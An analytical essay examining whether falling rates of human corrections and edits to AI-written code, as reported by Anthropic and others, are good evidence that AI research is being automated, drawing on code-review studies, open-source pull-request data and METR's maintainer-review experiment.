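# Do Falling Human Edits to AI-Written Code Measure the Automation of AI Research?

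## The claim that falling corrections show AI research being automated

The companies that build the most capable AI models use those models to build the next ones. In May 2026, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the shared codebase of their developer, Anthropic, up from the low single digits before the company released a preview of its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025. Engineers who used to type code now spend much of their day giving instructions and reading the model's output. It is natural to count how often they have to step in and fix something, and Anthropic reports that this number is falling.

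The claim appears in its strongest form in *When AI builds itself*, an essay Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for Anthropic in June 2026. They report that the rate at which staff "correct, redirect, or take over mid-task" from Claude has fallen steadily for a year. It has fallen even on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure beforehand what the answer looks like. They conclude, without qualification, that "Claude writes code that works." The essay includes no figure for the rate, only a chart of a related quantity, the share of sessions that a Claude model acting as judge scored as successful.

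Favaro and Clark conclude from the falling rate of corrections only that the code works. But they present that rate as part of the evidence for a much larger thesis, that AI is already speeding up its own development and may in time design its own successors (the field calls this recursive self-improvement). In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Clark said the main message was that AI progress is going to speed up. The essay's framing makes it natural to take the falling corrections as a sign that AI is taking over AI research.

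### How a change gets into the shared code

A software company keeps its code in one shared place, and a version-control system records every change with its author and date. In most teams, nobody edits the shared copy directly. Suppose an export button has stopped working, which is Anthropic's example of a beginner's task. An engineer working without AI makes a private copy of the code, finds the fault, rewrites a few lines and checks that the button works. The engineer then opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code that shows which lines would be removed and added. Automated tests run and flag anything the change has broken, but only where someone has written a test for it. A colleague reads the change and may ask for another version. Once the colleague approves, someone merges the change into the shared code, and it eventually reaches users or a training run.

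A coding agent is a model that can read files, write code and run it without help. It takes over the first half of this process. The engineer asks the agent to fix the button, and the agent searches the code, tries a repair, runs the tests and reports back. This exchange is called a session, and it normally ends in the same kind of pull request as before.

A person can intervene at several points. During the session, the engineer can stop the agent, tell it that it is looking in the wrong file, or take over the keyboard. Afterwards, the engineer can rewrite some lines by hand, and the reviewing colleague can send the change back. If the button turns out to be still broken a month later, somebody will open a new pull request to fix it, which looks like new work in the records.

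Anthropic's claim is about the correction rate, which is the share of AI work sessions in which a person corrects, redirects or takes over from the AI, by hand or by instruction. The edit rate is a narrower measure, the share of AI-written changes that a person alters by hand before the merge. If an engineer types "no, the other file", that counts toward the correction rate but not the edit rate.

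Machines now do some of the reviewing too. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can be merged. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) covers the team that builds Claude Code, where Claude writes roughly 90% of the code, and mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night. No human reviewer works at that pace, so some corrections a colleague would once have asked for may now happen between models, before any person looks at the code.

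### What AI research consists of

Writing code is one part of developing AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas, such as a new training technique that might help or an explanation for a model's behaviour, and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which involves collecting data and doing most of the coding. They run the experiments, which at large scale means spreading the job over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which gives them ideas for what to try next.

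AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do parts of this work. Chan and colleagues stress that it comes in degrees. A researcher who asks a model for hypotheses has automated a little of the work, while a company would have automated all of it if teams of AI researchers did every step from the idea to the analysis.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, divides the work more finely, borrowing its method from the US database that economists use to break jobs into tasks. It lists more than sixty tasks under six headings (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 3, the AI does large chunks under close human direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and course-corrects, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. One would expect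 the correction rate to fall as coding tasks move from 3 towards 5, but that rate doesn't measure who decides what to work on.

That gap matters because automation has been uneven. Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The usage figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) look much as those researchers expected. OpenAI sorted the output of its internal coding agents into Epoch's categories and found that research and infrastructure code dominated in January 2026. By August every category had grown, with notable rises in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Automation is also uneven within engineering. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated its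 agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

### Why forecasters want a day-to-day measure

How far AI research has been automated matters because the gains could compound if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's staff estimated that a model called Mythos made them four times more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that its author would "radically shorten" their forecasts if that estimate were correct. It also says that better measurement of such gains inside companies is hard but doable.

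The usual measures are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. Once models score close to the maximum, a benchmark is saturated and can't register further improvement. Favaro and Clark give two examples. Scores on SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software, rose from low single digits to saturation in two years. Scores on CORE-Bench, which asks a model to rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce the results, rose from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task a model can complete, gave Claude Mythos Preview a result of at least 16 hours and said this was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks.

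Even an unsaturated benchmark is a poor guide to what happens in real workplaces. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows how directly benchmark scores translate into productivity given the frictions of real work, and that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering. Epoch AI uses the term "streetlighting" for forecasters' habit of extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. Fine-tuning a small model makes a well-defined test problem, but the actual job is closer to coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success.

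Staff surveys are another possible source of evidence, but METR (2026) concluded that a survey of model use cited in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's reasons included the survey's sample size and framing, and its own earlier finding that people answer such questions with poor calibration.

Another option is to have outsiders assess the company. Anthropic gave METR deep access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's findings that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence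 that METR had found most informative, so the public can check little of the reasoning behind the conclusion.

Counting edits is appealing because the version-control system already stores every altered line, and the agent's software can log every session. The count comes from real tasks and doesn't rely on anyone's memory or estimates. A company could publish it every month without revealing how it trains its models. But Epoch AI warns about this kind of convenience. OpenAI similarly describes a related measure, the amount of code its researchers produce, as easy to gather but hard to interpret because its relationship to research progress is uncertain.

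### The inference in four premises

The argument is that people correct the AI's code less and less, so AI is taking over AI research. This inference requires four premises.

1. **The count measures needed corrections.** When the AI's work needs fixing, somebody fixes it in a way that the log picks up, and the log doesn't fill up with changes of taste or of mind.
2. **Reviewers look as hard as before.** A correction requires a flaw and also a person who notices it. If reviewers caught three flaws in four last year and catch three in eight now, corrections halve while the code stays exactly as bad as it was.
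3. **The tasks are comparable over time.** A team that hands its agent more routine repairs and fewer puzzles will see corrections fall without any change in the model.
4. **Better code means more automated research.** Coding has to be a large enough part of AI research, or tied closely enough to the rest, for an improvement in code to move the whole.

Premises 1 to 3 link a falling count of corrections to better code, and premise 4 links better code to the automation of research. If one of the first three fails, for example because reviewers have stopped checking the code, the count is bad evidence even about code quality. If premise 4 fails because coding is only loosely connected to the rest of research, Claude may write excellent code while people still do most of the work that advances AI.

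The four premises don't have to hold perfectly. A steep fall in corrections could still reflect better code even if people paid somewhat less attention or the tasks changed somewhat. And if a premise fails, the conclusion could still be true. METR reached its November estimate by other routes, and Anthropic had already published a more direct figure, which Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. But it is doubtful whether anyone can infer the progress of automation from the correction count.

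### The case for the inference

Engineers who correct AI-written code also depend on it working. A bad change to the software that trains models can crash the experiments its author is waiting for, and Favaro and Clark describe a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write, so they gain nothing directly by approving changes carelessly. This is a decent reason to expect that engineers who stop correcting code have stopped finding things to correct. But they are also under pressure to review quickly, since the typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024 and the company calls human review a new bottleneck.

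The trend also appears at every level of difficulty. If corrections were falling only because engineers had begun to give Claude easier work, the fall should disappear when tasks of similar difficulty are compared. Anthropic sorts its sessions into four groups, from trivial to open-ended, and reports improvement across them. OpenAI sees the same direction with different models and tools. EconoTimes reports that its agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI also finds its researchers delegating longer and higher-level work than they used to, so the correction rate may understate the improvement. The two companies' results are slightly less independent than they look, though, because both used AI classifiers to score the sessions.

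Some evidence that AI-written code is improving does not depend on human reviewers. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as real-world gains in training speed, since they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. But because every model takes the same test, the results can be compared across models, and reviewers paying less attention could not have produced the difference.

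Favaro and Clark defend premise 4 against the objection that choosing which problems to work on matters most, and that people still do the choosing. They answer that breakthrough ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, an AI that reliably writes and repairs code already does a good part of the work that advances the field, and each person who sets directions can steer far more work than before. This answer plausibly shows that reliable code is a real contribution to research, but it doesn't show how much research a given drop in corrections represents.

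## What counts as a human edit, and what makes its rate fall

A company can measure human intervention in AI-written code in at least six ways, and people often quote the result of one as if it were the result of another. The results can differ widely, even for the same change. Suppose the agent writes a 100-line repair for the export button. The engineer interrupts once to say that it has opened the wrong file, later renames a variable by hand in two of the lines, and merges the change. Three weeks later, a colleague rewrites 30 of the lines.

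| Measure | What it counts | Result for this change |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship share | Lines an AI wrote, as a share of all lines | 98 of 100 |
| Acceptance rate | AI suggestions or pull requests that people accept, as a share of those offered | Accepted |
| Correction rate | AI work sessions in which a person corrects, redirects or takes over, by hand or by instruction | Corrected |
| Edit rate | AI-written changes that a person alters by hand before the merge | Edited |
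| Rewriting after the merge | Merged AI-written code that somebody later alters | 30 of 100 lines |
| Revert rate | Merged changes that somebody later undoes completely | Not reverted |

People could correctly cite the 98 lines to argue that AI does nearly all the work, and the interruption to argue that it still needs supervision.

The acceptance rate goes back to autocomplete tools, which suggested a few words or lines at a time for programmers to accept or ignore. For agents, the closest equivalent is the share of their pull requests that a project merges. But a project can accept a pull request and still change a lot of it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in open-source projects. The projects merged 83.8% of them, but only 261, or 46% of all 567, were merged without further commits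 (a commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request can contain several). Rejections are hard to interpret too. Of the 92 rejected pull requests, 59 came with no explanation. For the rest, the reason was more often that the team had solved the problem another way than that the code was bad.

### What "90% of the code" meant

The authorship share has caused the most public confusion. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later he said in an interview that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said the prediction held on many teams but not uniformly. Various news articles relied on his first answer.

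Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes that answer. Its author, who had also talked to Anthropic employees, believed that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and more like 50% across the company. That figure would be closer to 90% if it included all code that was useful to anyone, such as scripts run once and thrown away. So the prediction looked roughly right or clearly wrong depending on whether throwaway scripts count as code, and Redwood doubted that most people who hear "90% of the code" think of such scripts. It asked Anthropic to publish a number in a more formal document and explain how the company had measured it.

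In a footnote to its June 2026 essay, Anthropic defines its figure of over 80% as the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. The leadership's public estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people. This definition is usable, but the higher figure still gets more attention. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* puts the leadership's estimate in its headline and the measured share further down.

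Other figures have different denominators. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated, while a company spokesperson said 70% to 90%. An Anthropic employee told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that Claude Tag, an agent that staff call on from a chat channel, lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. That figure covers one team and one tool, and it counts pull requests instead of lines, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

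None of these figures measures how much people correct, or even how much they type. Redwood Research points out that AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort, which raises the AI share while barely increasing useful output. To see the problem in Anthropic's own numbers, suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them handwritten. The eightfold rise in output makes that 800 lines, and if Claude wrote just over 80% of them, almost 160 lines remain that the company can't attribute to Claude, which is more than the engineer wrote before. The real number of handwritten lines is almost certainly much lower, given the gaps in attribution and the engineers who say they no longer write any code, but the authorship share alone can't show that.

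### Correcting without editing

Cherny also wrote that Claude had produced all of his code for more than two months, and that "I don't even make small edits by hand." He had shipped 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that. His edit rate was therefore zero, and it would have been zero whether Claude got all 49 changes right at the first attempt or he sent each one back five times with instructions. Nolan cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's assessment from around then that models still made subtle conceptual errors, over-complicated code and left dead code behind. An engineer who never edits by hand can tell the model to fix such problems or can leave them in, and the edit rate is the same either way. The rate also can't fall when a better model arrives, because it is already zero.

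Anthropic's correction rate is a better measure in this respect because it includes instructions, but someone has to decide which instructions are corrections. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 users, reports that a typical session has about four exchanges and that the user makes roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do. If the user's third message asks for a different layout, the user may be correcting a mistake, changing their mind, or moving to a step they had already planned. A person or a model reading the transcript has to guess which. Anthropic's phrase "correct, redirect, or take over" seems to cover changes of mind as well as mistakes, so some of what the rate counts isn't Claude's fault.

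Correcting code also takes knowledge. In the same study, the classifier rates a user's expertise partly by whether the user tends to correct Claude or Claude tends to correct the user. A novice who can't see what is wrong with code has little reason to object to it. If engineers increasingly use agents in parts of the codebase they don't know well, they may correct less for that reason alone.

Some sessions also have nobody present to correct the AI. For example, staff can tell Claude Tag to watch a channel for bug reports and open a pull request for each one. If people correct the AI in 30 of 100 attended sessions, and the company then adds 100 unattended sessions to the count, the correction rate drops from 30% to 15% without any change in the model or the people. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it called a substantial share of activity, from its study of users, but it hasn't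 said whether its internal correction rate excludes it too. The internal rate also covers only what people do "mid-task", so it may not count a fault that a colleague finds when reviewing the finished pull request.

### How much agent-written code goes in unmodified

The best public evidence on edits made before code is merged comes from open-source projects on GitHub, where anyone can read a pull request's history. The studies use data from late 2024 to mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. They still show how much the rate of human edits depends on what counts as an edit.

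Watanabe and colleagues compared pull requests made with Claude Code to an equal number that the same developers had made in the same projects without such tools. Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the humans' had a single commit, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They treat the other 45.1% of the agent's merged pull requests as having needed human revision.

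That overstates the hand editing. Of the 214 such pull requests, 88 had at least one later commit that named Claude as co-author. If Claude wrote all the later commits in those 88, people edited only the other 126 by hand, about 27% of everything merged. If a person also edited every one of the 88, the share is the full 45%. The true rate could be below this range if developers used AI without the co-author label, or above it if they edited code before opening the pull request, which the study couldn't see.

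In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from several coding agents, and found that the agent had written every commit in 54.1% of the merged ones. The similarity to Watanabe and colleagues' 54.9% is a coincidence, because the two studies measure different things. If an agent makes ten commits while a developer tells it what to fix, Watanabe and colleagues count the pull request as revised, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues count it as entirely the agent's work. For Claude Code alone, the share with only agent commits was 40.0%, based on 130 pull requests. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's Codex out of this calculation because its commits are unsigned and appear under the developer's name. They regard their figures as minimums, since any agent commit without a label counts as human.

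The definition makes an even bigger difference after the merge. For 22.9% of merged agent pull requests, somebody merged a fix touching at least one of the same files within 30 days. The share dropped to 4.5% when the researchers counted only fixes they had verified as repairing something the original pull request introduced. The first figure includes unrelated changes to frequently edited files, and the second misses repairs made after 30 days or in other files. The same agent opened 69.6% of the verified fixes and people opened 27.4%, so most of this repair work isn't human editing either.

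Studies that follow the code for longer find more human work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Sawada and colleagues that tracked 508 agent-generated files and found that humans wrote 83.2% of all commits to them. An agent's change can therefore be merged without any human edits and still be edited by people for months afterward. Much of this later editing may be normal development, since people also extend code that works.

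Reverts are easy to count, but most problems never lead to one, since an engineer who finds a small bug in a large change will usually patch the bug instead of reverting the whole change. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) summarises the Claude Code team's figures. Between June and September 2026, the team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%, so the number of reverts stayed very roughly the same. These figures are encouraging, though limited. If the team had simply started to approve bad code, the share would probably have risen, at least once the worst of that code had broken something.

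### Anthropic's chart of successful sessions

Anthropic supports the claim about falling corrections with its chart of session success. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. This looks like a second piece of evidence for the same conclusion.

The success rate isn't independent of the correction rate, though. A Claude model judges each session, and Anthropic defines a session as successful if Claude Code clearly did what the user wanted "without requiring corrections". A session in which the user had to correct the agent therefore counts as unsuccessful, so the success rate will tend to rise when corrections become rarer, for whatever reason.

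An engineer who used to read the agent's output closely and point out wrong assumptions might start skimming it instead. The agent's work would be the same, but the new transcripts would contain no corrections and the user would seem satisfied. Unless the judge detected the wrong assumptions on its own, it would score the new sessions as successes.

The measure is only partly circular. The judge can fail a session that nobody corrected, for instance because the agent gave up. "Requiring" might also cover corrections the user should have made but didn't. A judge that identified these well would add information, but Anthropic hasn't published how often it catches something the user missed. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the same judge model scored all six months, and a newer judge could be stricter or more lenient. Because the judge and the agent are both Claude models, they might also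 miss the same errors.

The chart gives a rough ceiling for the share of sessions that needed correction, which Anthropic doesn't otherwise publish. If 76% of open-ended sessions succeeded without corrections, then at most 24% needed one, compared with up to 74% six months earlier. A fall that large would be hard to explain by slight inattention. But some unsuccessful sessions will have failed for other reasons, so the actual correction rates could be well below these ceilings, and the fall could be smaller.

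Anthropic's study of its users shows how much the standard of success matters. Its strictest measure, "verified success", requires a favourable reading of the transcript and at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a passing test suite or a commit that matches the work. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and at least partial success 89% of the time. If Anthropic drew its internal chart with the verified measure, the chart would depend less on how closely engineers were paying attention, because their attention doesn't affect whether a test passes.

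Even then the user's behaviour would have some influence, because the signs of success and failure include explicit approval and pushback. People in management occupations did slightly better than software engineers on verified success, and Anthropic suggests this may partly be because managers are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. The study's data also can't show whether anyone used the code afterwards or threw it away.

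### Breaking the edit count into its parts

A person edits AI-written code by hand when a flaw reaches them, they notice it, and they decide to fix it themselves instead of telling the AI to. People also edit code that has nothing wrong with it, because they prefer it another way. Per 100 changes, this gives:

*hand edits = (flaws reaching the reviewer × share noticed × share of those fixed by hand) + edits of taste*

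The detection rate is the share of flaws that people notice. If they fix every flaw they notice, by whatever method, the number of escaped defects equals the number of flaws times one minus the detection rate.

Ignoring edits of taste, suppose that 100 changes contain 60 flaws, with at most one per change. The reviewers notice 40 of the flaws and fix each by hand, making 40 edits, but miss the other 20. A year later, the number of edits has dropped to 10. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

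| | Flaws | Noticed | Fixed by hand | Fixed by instruction | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Now, if the AI writes better code | 15 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Now, if reviewers notice less | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Now, if reviewers instruct instead of typing | 60 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

A company that tracked only hand edits would report the same fall from 40 to 10 in all three cases, so it couldn't tell which one had happened. The number of defects that get into the shared code drops by three quarters if the AI has improved, rises two and a half times if reviewers notice less, and stays the same if they have only stopped typing.

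If the count includes both direct edits and instructions to the AI, the total stays at 40 when reviewers switch from editing to instructing, so the switch no longer looks like an improvement. But the total is 10 both when the code is better and when reviewers have stopped noticing flaws. Telling those two cases apart requires an estimate of how many flaws the code had before review, or how many the review missed.

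In practice several of the factors will change at once, and because they multiply, small changes in each produce a large change in hand edits. Hand edits fall to a quarter if the number of flaws, the detection rate and the share fixed by hand each fall by 37%. In the example there would then be about 38 flaws, of which reviewers notice 16 and fix 10 by hand. The AI has become a good deal better, but reviewers miss 22 flaws, slightly more than the 20 they missed a year earlier. Someone who saw only the edit count would greatly overestimate the improvement in the code and wouldn't suspect that slightly more new defects were entering the shared codebase. The number of flaws also depends on how hard the tasks are, so even a real drop in flaws doesn't necessarily mean the model is better.

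Edits of taste probably make up a sizable share of human edits. Watanabe and colleagues sorted the revisions to the 214 pull requests by purpose, allowing more than one purpose for each. Fewer than half (47.7%) included a bug fix. Documentation changes appeared in 29.0%, restructuring in 27.1%, style changes in 23.4% and housekeeping in 21.0%. One revision changed a version number from "3.0.0-alpha01" to "3.0.0-alpha02". In 15.4%, somebody added a feature, which may only mean that they had thought of something else they wanted. Developers also added commits to 41.5% of the human-written pull requests, so a fair amount of revision seems to be part of making a change, whoever writes the first version.

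It isn't always clear whether an edit fixes a flaw or reflects the editor's taste. Removing duplicated code changes nothing for the user today, but it may keep someone from causing a bug next year by updating one copy and forgetting the other. Anthropic says that good code has to work and be understandable to the next engineer. It relies on its staff's opinions to judge the second quality. Many of them think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, but they don't all agree.

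Edits made for taste can also fall without the model getting better at programming. Claude Code reads a file in which a team can write down its conventions, and Claude Tag remembers preferences that people mention in a channel. An engineer who used to rename variables in every second change can state the naming rule once and stop renaming them. This saves work and lowers the edit rate, but the same model with the same instructions would have done as well a year earlier. People may also stop caring about the style of code they no longer expect to read.

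### Tests and AI reviewers that act before a person looks

The formula starts with flaws that reach the reviewer, and not every flaw that the AI writes gets that far. Agents test their own work, and other agents review it. So the first term has two parts of its own:

*flaws reaching the reviewer = flaws written × share that machines leave in*

Suppose the AI still writes 60 flaws per 100 changes, but tests and AI reviewers lead it to repair 45 of them before a human reviews the changes. The human reviewer receives 15 flaws, notices 10 and lets 5 through. These numbers are the same as those in the row for better code, even though the AI's first drafts have not improved.

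Anthropic now uses extensive automated checks of this kind. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) describes the tests that the team's agents run on their own work. End-to-end tests run the whole program as a user would. Property tests check that a general rule holds for many inputs, for example that reopening a saved file always gives back the same contents. Differential tests run two versions of a program on the same input and compare the results. After these tests, other agents search the change for bugs in parallel, and further agents vote on each finding and discard the unconvincing ones. According to paddo, a separate security review follows, and any unresolved finding there blocks the merge.

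These reviewers find enough to suggest that the filtering matters. Anthropic reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the share of its pull requests getting substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after a team of agents began reading nearly all of them. A comment doesn't always mean a flaw in the new code, and InfoQ mentions a case in which the AI reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. Still, review now seems to produce more requests for changes than it used to, while people make fewer of them.

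If AI agents have taken over some of the correcting, that is itself automation. Reviewing code is skilled work that takes up a lot of engineers' time, so if agents do it well, people are doing less of the work of developing AI. A fall in human edits caused by AI reviewers is therefore good evidence that a system of writers, testers and reviewers needs less human help. It is weaker evidence about the model's ability to write correct code at the first attempt, and may better reflect how much computing power the company uses for checking.

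The benefit depends on which flaws the machines remove. If they remove the obvious ones, the flaws left for the human reviewer are harder to spot. In the example, a person might then notice 3 of the 15 remaining flaws instead of 10. Hand edits would fall from 40 to 3, a drop of more than 90%, while escaped defects would fall only from 20 to 12. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them. That is a respectable result, since human engineers had missed every one, but about two thirds would still have escaped both reviews.

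A reviewer that resembles the writer may miss the same things. Paddo's main complaint about the Claude Code team's process is that every reviewer in it is a Claude model. Paddo logged 51 reviews in which a different model checked a change that Claude had already passed, and in 29 of those reviews it found a serious bug. This is one developer's record, and the changes paddo sent for a second review may have been unusually risky. But a rate of 57% is high enough to raise doubt that a change is clean just because Claude found nothing in it.

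The people who remain in the process have a different job. In Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop*, a customer training page, AI reviewers run the same checks on every pull request, and people judge whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable. Someone asking whether a change was a good idea will make few hand edits to it, however many small flaws it contains.

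The Claude Code team goes further and deliberately reduces human review time. Once its automated reviews were deep and covered most changes, the team began to look for the smallest amount of human review time that doesn't raise reverts or incidents (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). This is sensible for a software team if most of the damage shows up as reverts or incidents. But it makes the number of human edits a result of policy. Hand edits will fall as the team cuts the time people have to make them, even if Claude's code stays the same.

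## What code reviewers find and what they miss

The correction count can only reflect problems that people notice. Software researchers were studying what reviewers notice long before AI wrote much code, and found that reviewers comment mostly on how code is written and organised, and less often on bugs.

### Code review before AI

Formal review goes back to Michael Fagan's *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976), which describes a procedure used at IBM. A few people studied the code alone, then met under a moderator to go through it and list its errors. The programmer fixed the errors and the moderator checked the fixes. In one business program, inspections caught about four fifths of the errors that the team found during development. That total excludes errors nobody found, but it is still good evidence that people can catch a lot of bugs by reading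 code if they spend enough time on it.

Few teams review code like this today. Normally one colleague reads the changed lines on a screen when there is time. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on nine million reviewed changes at Google, interviews with 12 employees and a survey of 44. The median change was 24 lines long, and most changes had a single reviewer. Google originally introduced review to make developers write code that their colleagues could understand, rather than to find bugs.

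*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classifies 759 problems that people found in nine industrial and 23 student reviews. Three quarters of them made the code harder to understand or change, as a misleading name or a duplicated block does, but had no effect on what the software visibly did.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) asked developers at Microsoft why they review code, and the top answer was to find defects. But only 14% of the 570 review comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified were about defects, as Osmani (2026) recounts in *The Code Nobody Reads*. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) cites a later Microsoft paper that concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", at least not deep errors of logic.

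Still, the amount of reviewing does seem to matter for bugs. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) compared components of three large open-source projects by the share of changes that had been reviewed and by how actively reviewers had taken part. It estimated that low coverage went with up to two extra defects per component after release, and low participation with up to five. This is a correlation, and neglected components may have had other problems. But it suggests that approval from someone who barely engaged with a change is weak evidence of the change's quality.

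Reading speed also matters. Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) reports on 2,500 reviews at Cisco. When reviewers read faster than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Cohen's company sold the review software Cisco used, and the slower reviewers may have had buggier code, but the general point is fairly uncontroversial. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research as showing that attention limits review, and that the size of a change and how widely it is scattered affect how many defects reviewers find.

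### Tidier code with the same bugs

If most review findings concern style and clarity, corrections can fall a long way while bugs stay as common as before. Suppose a team's reviewers make 100 corrections a month, 75 for clarity and 25 for function, the proportions that Mäntylä and Lassenius found. If a new model writes tidier code and clarity corrections drop to 15, the total falls by 60%, to 40, but the reviewers still correct 25 bugs a month and presumably miss as many as before.

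A company could check for this by sorting its corrections by type. In the example, functional corrections would rise from a quarter of the total to more than 60%. Anthropic does not give this breakdown.

Clearer code makes a model more useful to a research team, but in this case the code doesn't fail any less often than before. Someone who hears that corrections have fallen by 60% will probably assume otherwise.

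### METR's experiment with project maintainers

The best evidence on how careful reviewers judge AI-written code comes from METR. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two open-source projects. In 38% of attempts, the model's code passed the tests that the original human authors had written. METR then read 15 of the attempts and wouldn't have merged any of them as they stood. Even those that passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of work on average to fix problems such as missing tests and poor documentation. That model is now far out of date, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

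METR published a larger and better study in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing benchmark with hand-checked tasks. The code came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main comparison, METR submitted only code that had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers worked in GitHub as usual and either accepted each change or requested more work. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other reviewers rated their reviews highly.

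METR also mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. It didn't tell the maintainers which patches these were, though they may sometimes have guessed or recognised an old one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches and asked for changes to the other 15 or so.

That is a lot of disagreement, but it was mostly about the last few details, since the maintainers judged the average human patch to be 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR attributes the disagreement partly to subjectivity. The set-up may also have contributed, because the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automated checks and were looking at old issues. The figure is also imprecise. It comes from 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could easily be 55% or 80%.

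METR divided each AI patch acceptance rate by 68% to allow for this noise, so a model whose code the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Across the five models, the adjusted scores averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated test scores. The difference looks larger when METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers.

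Some of the rejections were for verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem even though every test passed. So a change can pass automated checks with a functional bug that a careful reader would have caught. If engineers increasingly accept whatever passes the tests, such bugs will enter the shared code without a recorded correction.

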